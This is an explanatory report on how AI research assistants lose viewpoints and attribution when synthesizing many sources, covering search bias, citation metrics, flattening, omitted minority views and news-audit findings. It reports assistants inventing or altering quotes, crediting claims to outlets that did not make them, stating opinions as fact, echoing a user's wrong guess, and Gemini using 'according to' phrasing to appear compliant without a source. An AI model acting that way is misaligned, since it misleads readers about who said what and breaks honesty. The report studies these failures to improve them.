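# Keeping viewpoints and attribution intact when AI synthesizes many sources

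## What a synthesis of many sources can lose

An AI research assistant searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer with citations. Its core is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which writes by repeating this prediction. Some assistants answer within seconds from a few web pages. Others, marketed as "deep research" tools, take many search steps and write a long report. Both produce a synthesis, a single text that reports the contents of a set of sources on a question. Encyclopedia entries and literature reviews are older examples.

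In a 2026 survey of nine countries, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, according to Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism figures that Abu-Fadel reported in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026). Many of these people probably never open the documents behind the answer. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of respondents across 27 markets used chatbots for news, and only 4% of all respondents always or often clicked through to the original source. These shares are rough because people report such habits inaccurately, but they suggest that more than half of the people who use chatbots for news usually see only the synthesis.

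### From question to cited report

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the steps a user sees. The user describes the outcome they want and may limit the search to chosen websites or files. ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can change, then carries out the research and returns a structured report with citations or links.

Several LLMs, called agents, usually share the work of synthesizing sources, each with its own instructions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source deep research tools and found the same roles in all of them. A searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns, a researcher turns the condensed material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to the game of telephone, in which a message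 changes as players whisper it down a line.

A synthesis can start to lose viewpoints at the planning stage. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) defines query planning as turning a complex question into a sequence of smaller ones. These smaller questions determine what the tool looks for. If a tool splits a question about homework into "how much does homework raise results?" and "which subjects gain most?", neither query is worded to find studies that showed no gain. In MS-Agent, one of the tools that Hirsch and colleagues examined, the orchestrator writes the plan before the first web search, so it has not yet seen which answers the sources give.

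The search step then determines which documents the later agents see, and this selection can bias a text even when its wording is neutral. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada of 1330, in which Wallachia fought Hungary. Of 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles, only two appeared in more than one language edition, and 91% of the citations in the Romanian article supported the Romanian account. Language explains part of the pattern, since Romanian editors read Romanian historians, but a research assistant that searches in one language has the same limit. It may also find claims only at second hand. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that the 2025 tools from Google and OpenAI relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original work, so other writers had already rephrased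 the claims before the tools read them.

A tool may keep only a few sentences from a page of thousands of words. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which reader agents pass on snippets of evidence and tag each one with an identifier derived from the page's web address. The tag preserves the link to the document but not the sentence before the snippet or the name of the person the page quotes. A snippet can therefore include "homework raises test results" but omit "The minister told reporters".

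When an LLM turns the notes into continuous prose, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue in *AI is (not) the new*, something is lost that no interface can repair. An index or a search engine points to a document, which keeps its author and its institutional home. An LLM generates a new text from what it has retrieved, and a claim from a peer-reviewed paper can come out in the same prose as one from a chat forum. They argue that citations added afterwards point to sources whose identity the model has already erased. Their argument rests on how the models work, not on measurements, and they grant that retrieval makes the loss only partial. Tagged snippets should reduce it further. Still, the figures of Hirsch and colleagues fit the idea that the trouble comes from combining sources. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sampled sentences, and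 the other agents in 17% to 93%, counting both missing citations and invented content as mistakes.

The last step is attaching citations. Each citation is a separate claim that a source supports a sentence, and that claim can be false even when the sentence is true. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of public AI search engines, often found statements that cited an irrelevant source even though another source on the same list supported them.

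### An invented example: ten sources on homework

The following example and its findings are invented. A parent asks a research assistant whether homework in primary school raises test scores. The assistant finds ten documents.

| Source | Kind of document | Finding or claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | Study | Homework raises results |
| B | Study of a pupil survey | Homework raises results |
| C | Study of the same survey as B | Homework raises results |
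| D | Study of the same survey as B | Homework raises results |
| E | News report | A minister claims that homework raises results |
| F | Study | Homework raises results |
| G | Study | No gain |
| H | Study | No gain |
| I | Study with a small sample | No clear gain, but the sample is too small to rule one out |
| J | Study | A gain only for pupils over ten |

A source is a document the assistant drew on. The holder of a claim is the person or body that asserts it. This may be someone the source quotes rather than its author or publisher. In E, the newspaper is the publisher and the minister is the holder. Attribution means telling the reader who holds a claim and which source it appears in.

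A position is an answer to the question that at least one holder defends. The ten documents contain three: that homework raises results, that it does not, and that it does so only for pupils over ten. Study I defends none of these, because its data leave the matter open. A minority position is one with fewer relevant holders than some other position. In this set, "no gain" and the age limit in J are both minority positions.

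A careless count of the right-hand column gives six sources for a gain, three against and one conditional. That count gives a politician's remark the same weight as a study, treats an inconclusive result as negative, and includes one group of pupils three times. The six sources for a gain contain only three separate bodies of evidence.

### Four losses

Misattribution means crediting a claim to a source, person or group that did not make it. "Study G found that homework helps only pupils over ten" is a misattribution because the finding comes from J. "The newspaper claims that homework raises results" is also one, because the newspaper was only reporting someone else's claim. The second kind is easier to miss because a reader who checks the citation will find the claim in the newspaper.

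A synthesis can also restate an opinion as a fact. Suppose it says "Homework raises test results" and cites E without mentioning the minister. The minister may well be right, but the reader can no longer tell that the claim rests on a politician's word. *Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for research tools, has a separate score for a related fault, presenting a heavily debated topic as settled. It compares the certainty of a report with the ambiguity of the evidence.

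Flattening means reporting sources that disagree as if they agreed, or as one blended view, as in "Research shows that homework has a modest effect." Creanga and colleagues write of "hallucinated consensus" and give an example in which one source puts the casualties of a battle at 15,000 and another at 1,500. A model that averages them produces 8,250, a figure in neither source. Reporting both numbers with their sources would correctly show that the accounts conflict.

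The fourth loss is the omission of a minority position, as in a report on the ten sources that never mentions J. It is hard to notice from the text alone because nothing on the page is wrong. Comparing the report with another summary may not reveal it either. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses 2023 work by Huang and colleagues, who pointed out that systems for summarising opinions may suppress minority views even when their summaries are close in meaning to the ones they are compared with.

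Efforts to prevent omission can go too far and create false balance, which gives a weakly supported position the same standing as a well supported one. A homework report would do this if it presented the minister's remark and studies G and H as two equal sides. To identify false balance, Creanga and colleagues distinguish matters of interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from matters of fact, such as a casualty count. Reporting that two counts conflict does not imply that both are equally good.

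### Why good citations do not prevent the other losses

Each of the four losses can occur without the others. Suppose a faultless synthesis reports the ten homework sources one by one, with one correct citation for each. Swapping the citations of G and J misattributes two findings but keeps all three positions. Deleting the words "a minister claims" presents an opinion as fact, though its citation still leads to the page that contains it. Merging the findings of A, F, G and H into "homework has at most a small effect" hides their disagreement, even though all four studies support the new sentence if the gains in A and F were small. Removing the sentence on J omits its finding but leaves every remaining statement and citation correct.

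Two measures distinguish these cases. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is attached to. Position coverage is the share of the sources' positions that appear in the synthesis. The text with the swapped citations scores 8 out of 10 on citation accuracy and 3 out of 3 on position coverage. A text that reports only the gains in A, B, C, D and F scores 5 out of 5 on citation accuracy but 1 out of 3 on position coverage.

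The arithmetic of citation accuracy shows why. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate it from two grids, each with a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every source that the tool lists. In the citation grid C, a cell holds 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it does not. In the support grid S, a cell holds 1 if the source really supports the statement. Multiplying the grids cell by cell and adding up gives

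citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC.

In an illustration by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, an answer makes seven citations, and the cited source supports the statement in four of them, so the answer's accuracy is 4/7. A statement that the tool never wrote has no row in either grid, so leaving out G, H and J does not lower the accuracy score. To fill the support grid, they used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. On 100 checks, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human annotators' verdicts, which they call moderate agreement.

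The same audit measured balance separately. On 168 debate questions, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either a statement for or a statement against. In August 2025, the deep research mode of GPT-5 had the highest citation accuracy of the six configurations in their main comparison, 79.1%, and the lowest rate of one-sided answers, but that rate was still 54.7%. Higher citation accuracy did not always come with better balance. Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper reached 62.1% citation accuracy, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, but it gave one-sided answers to 94.8% of the questions, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5 with web search. The companies have since replaced these models, so current ones may score differently. The test for balance is also lenient, because one sentence on each side is enough to pass. A homework report with "yes"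 and "no" but without the age limit in J would count as balanced.

Summaries of political opinion, studied under more controlled conditions, can also be faithful to an article while omitting many of its key points. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) defines two measures. Coverage is the share of the article's key points that the summary includes. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's points that are key points of the article. If an article makes six key points and a summary repeats two of them and adds nothing, its faithfulness is 1 and its coverage is 1/3.

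Ri and colleagues then tested automatic scoring tools on 370 pairs of articles and summaries that they had built with known faithfulness and coverage scores. AlignScore, a program that checks factual consistency, correlated at 0.65 with faithfulness and 0.26 with coverage. An LLM judge instructed to rate coverage correlated at 0.71 with coverage and 0.39 with faithfulness. A developer who tracks only one of these scores learns little about the other. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a gap between the two in a small model, which cited only 40% of the relevant papers although 58% of its cited claims had support in the cited source.

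Position coverage can also miss an omitted viewpoint, because it counts only positions that are present in the sources. If the homework search had returned only A to F, a report saying that everyone finds a gain would score 1 out of 1.

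## Finding sources so that every position is present

If a search on the homework question returns only sources A to F, the LLM writing the report has no document to cite for researchers who find no gain, even if it learned about them in training. The search results depend on the query's wording, the search engine's ranking, the search language and the collection searched.

### How the wording of a question selects evidence

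Keyword search scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search converts the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks documents by how close the lists are. If a query already contains an answer, both methods tend to favour documents that share the query's vocabulary. The query "homework raises results" shares three words with a study titled "Homework raises results in arithmetic" and one with "No link between homework and attainment". A tool that reads only the first few results may never open the second study.

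Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured the effect in small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents. Because a program generated each world, they knew the right answer and which documents supported it. The agents had a keyword search tool that returned up to three results and a second tool that opened one document. In one experiment the user asked a question, such as who wrote a set of tables, and in half the trials added a wrong guess with the words "but I'm not sure — can you check?" Equal numbers of documents supported the wrong and the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points the wrong guess lowered each of three rates, in about 200 pairs of trials per model.

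| Model | Correct final answer | Search returned evidence for the right answer | Agent opened that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | no detected loss | no detected loss | no detected loss |

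The two GPT models failed mostly because their searches often didn't return the evidence against the guess. Qwen3-Next usually received that evidence but opened it less often. The next three models usually opened it and still gave more wrong answers, so better searching alone would not have fixed the problem.

These effects may differ in size on the open web, because the search tool matched words literally. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether an agent was looking for confirmation or copying the user's guess into its query, but either habit hides the opposing documents.

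On health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that questions presupposing the correct answer produced the most correct responses, neutral questions fewer, and questions presupposing the wrong answer the fewest, across all its models and datasets. A leading question therefore helps if its guess is right, but a person still looking for the answer cannot know whether it is.

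Even for a neutral question, different wordings can lead to different documents. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues on systems that decide for themselves when to search. In that work, rephrasing a question without changing its meaning altered both when the systems searched and the quality of their answers.

### What the ranking puts first

The order of search results can change the answer even when the results stay the same. In another experiment by Xiao and Yu, the first page always held one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the wrong-answer and right-answer documents changed. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents. When the wrong-answer document came first, nine of ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 7.6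 to 66 points.

Some agents adopted the wrong answer because they never opened the right document. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened that document, but did in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document.

When Xiao and Yu instead put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models. That comparison changed several things at once, because the agents no longer had to judge documents by nine-word snippets or spend tool calls opening them. It still suggests giving the model every document in full, as a precaution, when the collection is small like the homework set.

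A source ranks high mostly because it matches the query well, and LLMs seem to show the same preference when they weigh what they have read. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) reports that Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that LLMs often put a document's relevance to the question above signs of its credibility, and that human readers judge differently. In the homework set, an LLM could therefore give more weight to news report E, in which a minister answers the parent's question almost word for word, than to a cautious source such as study I.

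### Which outlets reach the answer

Huang and colleagues gave several systems 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search cited a median of three sources per answer, whereas a first page of Google results lists nine or ten. The 100 websites that GPT-4o-mini cited most included 40 of the 100 that appeared most often in ordinary Google results. The 100 cited most by Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its results, included about 81 of those same 100 sites.

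GPT took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference sites, compared with about 10% for both Google systems. It took 0.1% from social media and forums, compared with 13.4% for ordinary Google results. Leaving out forums probably removes many errors, but on a question like homework it also removes most of the places where parents and teachers speak for themselves.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the largest audit of how AI search cites news in real use. It covers 366,087 citations from 24,069 conversations, held between March and May 2025 on a website where users put a question to two AI search models and compare the answers. The 12 models came from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the citations led to news outlets. The top twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's.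 Reuters alone received 22.8% of those from OpenAI's models.

Yang also scored each outlet by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared its links. Most citations went to outlets in the centre. Outlets with a mainly Democratic audience received 14.5% of news citations at OpenAI, 23.6% at Perplexity and 26.3% at Google. Those with a mainly Republican audience received 0.3%, 1.2% and 0.8%, roughly 20 to 50 times less.

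These scores describe an outlet's audience, not what an article argues, so a Reuters report that quotes both parties counts as one citation from the centre. Yang could not determine which part of the systems causes the imbalance, and the companies have since replaced these models. Still, an argument that appears mainly in outlets with Republican readers would have had little chance of reaching these answers. User ratings are unlikely to correct this, because in 1,534 comparisons Yang found no detectable link between the answer a user preferred and the political leaning or quality of the outlets it cited.

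Low-quality outlets were rare in Yang's data, but the users asked mostly about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment. Good sources on local elections are harder to find, because few outlets cover these races and a site built to promote one candidate can supply much of the available coverage. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, tested seven chatbots with election questions in 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper. Only one answer told the reader that a site it cited was partisan.

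The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. With 24 answers per chatbot, that is 17 answers against 7, so the ranking of the chatbots in between means little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These add up to exactly 48.2%, so apparently no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, which may explain the difference.

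NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its prompts involved twelve partisan sites it had chosen in advance, so the rate for ordinary election questions may well be lower.

A separate test by the US broadcaster NPR had a similar result for ChatGPT, which cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 responses about competitive House races, roughly half of the total (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. Google's products avoided promoting the sites (Huo, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026), so a search system can keep them out.

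Ordinary search has similar weaknesses. In a test with NewsGuard, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to it. The failure rates are not strictly comparable, because a chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

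Searching in another language may not bring in different sources. Yang describes a 2025 study by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, who asked Microsoft Copilot the same questions in five languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. In every language, Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from the UK and the US. A search for Taiwanese views therefore needs queries in Chinese and either a restriction to Taiwanese websites or a list of specific local outlets to consult.

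### Databases that lead to different verdicts

A model's verdict on a claim can depend on where its evidence came from. Biswas and Uzuner took claims that fact-checkers or scientists had already labelled and retrieved evidence on each from Wikipedia, PubMed (an index of biomedical research) and Google. Five LLMs then judged every claim using each source's evidence separately and all of it merged. These are the shares of correct verdicts for one of the models, Llama 3.1 405B.

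| Claims | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google | All three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (SciFact) | 44.3% | 61.7% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Social and political controversies (AVeriTeC) | 34.0% | 27.3% | 44.4% | 57.4% |
| US political statements (LIAR) | 25.6% | 20.3% | 41.5% | 32.0% |
| Health (PubHealth) | 35.3% | 32.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |

No source was best for every subject. PubMed led on biomedical claims and came last on the other three sets. Merging sources raised accuracy by 13 points over Google alone on the controversies, made almost no difference on health claims and lowered it by 9.5 points on the political statements. The biomedical abstracts probably diluted the relevant evidence on political statements, since they contain nothing useful about a senator's speech, but Biswas and Uzuner did not test this.

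Keeping the databases apart also shows where they disagree. Biswas and Uzuner propose reporting the model's confidence in its verdict for each database, measured as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that verdict. A probability of 0.9 gives −0.11, and one of 0.4 gives −0.92. A wide spread across databases signals uncertainty. The verdicts have to appear next to the scores, because "supported" on PubMed and "refuted" on Google get the same score if each has a probability of 0.9.

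### A search procedure, applied to the homework question

Before searching, the searcher, human or AI, removes any assumed answer from the question and lists the answers that someone might defend. If a parent asks, "Why does homework raise test scores in primary school?", the question becomes "Does homework in primary school change test scores?" Homework could raise scores, lower them, make no difference or help only some pupils.

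Each answer gets its own query, in words its defenders would use, and the neutral question gets one too. The invented results below continue the ten-source example.

| Query | Collection | Documents returned |
|---|---|---|
| Why does homework raise test scores in primary school? | Web | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Homework and test scores in primary school | Web | A, B, C, E, F, G |
| No effect of homework on primary school test scores | Web | A, E, G, H |
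| Homework lowers primary school test scores | Web | E, G, H |
| Effect of homework by age of pupil | Index of education research | F, I, J |

The leading question misses G, H, I and J, all the studies that found no gain, no clear gain or a gain only for older pupils. The neutral query adds G, but J appears only after searching a research index for differences between pupils. The query for harm returns no document arguing that there is harm. This is worth recording because it shows readers that the position was searched for and not found, rather than overlooked. The parent's own question remains useful as one query among five.

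Writing a real opposite takes some care. Biswas and Uzuner had an LLM negate each claim and searched for both versions. For the claim that 5% of perinatal deaths are due to low birth weight, the LLM wrote that 95% are not, which means the same thing. "Pupils without homework score lower" would be a similar mistake in the homework search.

In their results, the second search usually helped a little. Accuracy rose in 44 of the 60 combinations of model, dataset and source, and fell in 15. With Google as the source, it rose in 18 of 20, by a median of about one and a half points. Accuracy on single claims is only an indirect sign of how many positions a search finds, and the second search could improve position coverage more than it improved accuracy.

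Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence is simpler, but it has had mixed results. When Xiao and Yu added such an instruction to the trials with a wrong guess, accuracy rose 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing evidence, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points. Separate queries at least let you check that the searches took place.

Running each query in a fresh session also works better. Xiao and Yu gave agents a fabricated record of ten earlier steps along a dead end and checked whether they changed course. Qwen3-Next changed course in every trial without a record, in 87% after ten neutral steps and in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models changed course 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the neutral steps. An agent that has just read six studies in favour of homework may be similarly slow to look for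 other positions, although the experiment did not test this.

The list of answers will be incomplete at first. If G mentions that other researchers found gains only in certain subjects, "it depends on the subject" becomes a new answer with its own query. It is reasonable to stop when new queries and a second database return no new answers.

The searcher logs every query, the collection, the date and the documents returned, with a reason for each document left out. Systematic reviews in medicine already include such a record. Here it is mainly useful for finding rules that remove a position by accident. For example, if J is the only small study among those that reach a conclusion, the neutral-sounding rule "Exclude studies with fewer than 200 pupils" deletes the age limit from the report. The log lets a reader distinguish such rules from harmless exclusions, such as leaving out a study of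 secondary schools or a blog post that repeats A.

The last check is for retractions, the notices by which journals withdraw published papers. AI tools are unreliable here. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked every tool to do five things: give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether a journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. In the topic overviews and article lists, the tools included retracted papers without a warning for between 2 and 8 of the 15.

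The grading was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as wrong, and newer versions may do better. But the searcher can do the check without an LLM, by looking up each study on the journal's page and in the Retraction Watch database, from which Labenbacher and colleagues took their papers. If a journal had retracted J, the log would keep the entry with the retraction as the reason, and the report could no longer present the age limit as a research finding.

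## Recording who says what, and how firmly

After the search, the research assistant reads the documents and takes notes on their claims. The agent that writes the report may see only these notes. If so, it cannot restore a speaker's name or a "may" that they leave out. The notes need a separate entry for each claim, because one document can contain claims by several people. Each entry gives the claim's holder, source, kind, scope and hedges.

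### What goes into an entry

The entry should name who made the claim and give their role, since the role can change how a reader takes the claim. In an answer about why Ukraine's president does not wear suits, Perplexity attributed a statement to a "commentator" who was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, include this case in their catalogue of such errors, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

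The source field names the document and copies the relevant passage word for word. If the document repeats a claim from elsewhere, the entry lists each source in the chain. In a case from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), Gemini repeated a claim that a gesture by Elon Musk was meant to appeal to white supremacists, and cited a Wikipedia page. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article. An entry that listed only "Wikipedia" would not show that the claim came from a newspaper.

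A claim can be a finding, an interpretation or an opinion. A finding is something the holder measured or observed, such as a difference in test scores between two groups of pupils. An interpretation is an explanation or conclusion the holder draws from findings, for example that homework helps because it gives pupils more practice. An opinion is a judgement, or an assertion for which the holder offers no evidence. The sentence "homework raises results" is a finding when researchers report it from their data and an opinion when a minister asserts it without evidence, so the note-taker has to read the surrounding text to tell which it is.

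The scope of a claim is the people, places, period and conditions the holder applies it to. ChatGPT once wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", but the figure was for the UK alone.

Hedges are words such as "may" and "suggests" that show how sure the holder is. Their opposites, such as "clearly" and "proves", also belong in the entry. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, uses the linguist Ken Hyland's distinction between how well the evidence supports a claim, how strongly its authors word it, and how widely other researchers accept it. The hedge field records only the wording. If a note-taker finds a study convincing and changes its "may" to "does", they replace the authors' judgement with their own, and later readers of the notes cannot tell.

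### How often news answers lose this information

The BBC and the EBU published the study behind the toolkit in October 2025, and it is one of the largest tests of these errors. Twenty-two public service broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own content where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

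In all, 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. Of these answers, 2,709 were to the shared questions. On each criterion, the journalists could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know". A significant issue was one that could materially mislead a reader. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest rates among the broadcasters.

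| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue | Out of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 2,709 answers | 26–67% |
| Sourcing (missing, wrong or unverifiable) | 31% | 2,709 answers | 14–51% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 2,709 answers | 8–40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 2,709 answers | 4–24% |
| Direct quotes | 12% | 1,053 answers that contained quotes | 2–25% |
| Opinion shown as fact | 6% | 2,709 answers | 1–17% |
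| Editorial wording credited to the broadcaster | 6% (141) | 2,221 answers that used or referred to its content | 2–15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" that were wrong or that the journalists could not verify, because the link led to a different organisation or there was no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

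The 12% rate for quotes applies only to answers that contained quotes. Most answers had none, so it corresponds to 128 answers, or about 5% of all answers. The 6% rate for opinions counts only significant problems in separating opinion from fact, and it differed little among the four assistants. Including milder cases, about 24% of answers had some problem of this kind.

### What the errors looked like

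When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot wrote that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the politician Alexandr Vondra's view, taken from an interview, but Copilot stated it as fact. When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated the tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as if it were undisputed, although several economists had rejected it. Notes that recorded who held each view and labelled it "opinion" would have prevented both errors.

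Attributing a view to the wrong source causes a different kind of damage. In its answer to the question about Orbán, Gemini referred to "critics, including SVT and other news sources", but SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had only reported other people's criticism. In another answer, Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. The remark came from Tom Simonts, a financial economist. Readers could reasonably conclude that SVT campaigns against Orbán and that VRT promotes Nvidia.

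Copilot likewise credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an "analysis" finding that climate change had raised the risk of fires around Los Angeles. That conclusion came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The EBU lists the case under opinions, but a researcher's conclusion about risk is probably an interpretation, and readers would want to know that a scientist had reached it. If a record labeled claims only as fact or opinion, neither label would fit this one well.

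When asked what China exports, Copilot referred to a Czech Radio article about a debate between two people with opposing views, but gave only one of the views. This can easily happen when a note-taker writes one entry per document, because an entry for "debate on Chinese exports" may record only the first speaker's view. Writing one entry per claim would have produced at least two entries, attributed to two different speakers.

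Sometimes an assistant found nothing in a source and attributed a claim to it anyway. Perplexity found nothing on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". A search that finds nothing belongs in the search log, not among the claims.

The editorial wording in the last row of the table came from the assistants themselves. ChatGPT called Trump's method for setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Because an entry contains the source's own words, a checker can see that the assistant added the adjectives.

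### Altered quotations

Readers expect the words between quotation marks to be exact. When Birmingham's refuse collectors went on strike, the leader of their union spoke of "savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted this as "drastic pay reductions", which softened the tone, and the same answer contained two other quotes that appear to be invented. Perplexity also changed the European Parliament's statement that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet", which is a different claim.

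Assistants can also repeat mistakes from their sources. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had called the trade war "a very stupid thing to do", but several media outlets had shortened the quote, and ChatGPT probably got its version from them. Listing each source the quote passed through would show that it came through another outlet and needed checking against a recording or transcript.

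A simple program can catch most altered quotes by searching for the quoted words in the saved text of the source. This test fails for translations, so the entry should keep the original sentence beside the translated one. It also misses accurate quotes attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed the description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky, but the article it cited attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister. The copied passage should therefore include the words that identify the speaker.

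### How far the news results carry

Rates for individual broadcasters ranged from 26% to 67%, and each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers. The EBU's possible explanations include the assistants' weaker command of some languages, the strength of a broadcaster's online presence, and differences in how journalists applied the scale. The study cannot separate these effects, so its conclusions about the four assistants overall are much more reliable than comparisons between countries.

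The request to use the broadcaster's content may be why Gemini wrote "according to" so often, since the phrase let it appear to comply without finding a suitable article. Few people ask for news this way, so false credit to a particular broadcaster is probably less common in everyday use. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they were judging how assistants treated their own work while calling for tighter regulation of AI companies. The study did not include answers written by people for comparison, so it cannot show how often a journalist summarising the same articles would make these mistakes.

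Only the BBC has an earlier round, with answers from December 2024. Between the rounds, the share of BBC answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant problems in telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough because the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, and the questions changed. The first round also used paid versions of at least three of the assistants, which may hide some of the improvement, but the second had fewer fast-moving stories, which probably made it easier.

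The companies have replaced these models, so repeating the study would be valuable. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a second international round. Coverage of an EBU event in July 2026 still gave the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)).

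### Scientific findings that grow in the summary

A summary can name every source correctly and still drop the scope and hedges of their claims. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Leaving out the 29 makes an effect found in 86% of the investigated events look like one found in 11%.

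Here the lost detail made the finding look weaker, but summaries of research more often err by making findings look stronger. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

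They counted a conclusion as generalized if it had at least one of three features. The first is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is the present tense, because "reduced" describes the people in a study and "reduces" describes people in general. The third is a recommendation, as when a study reports that patients benefited from a therapy and a summary adds that doctors should recommend it.

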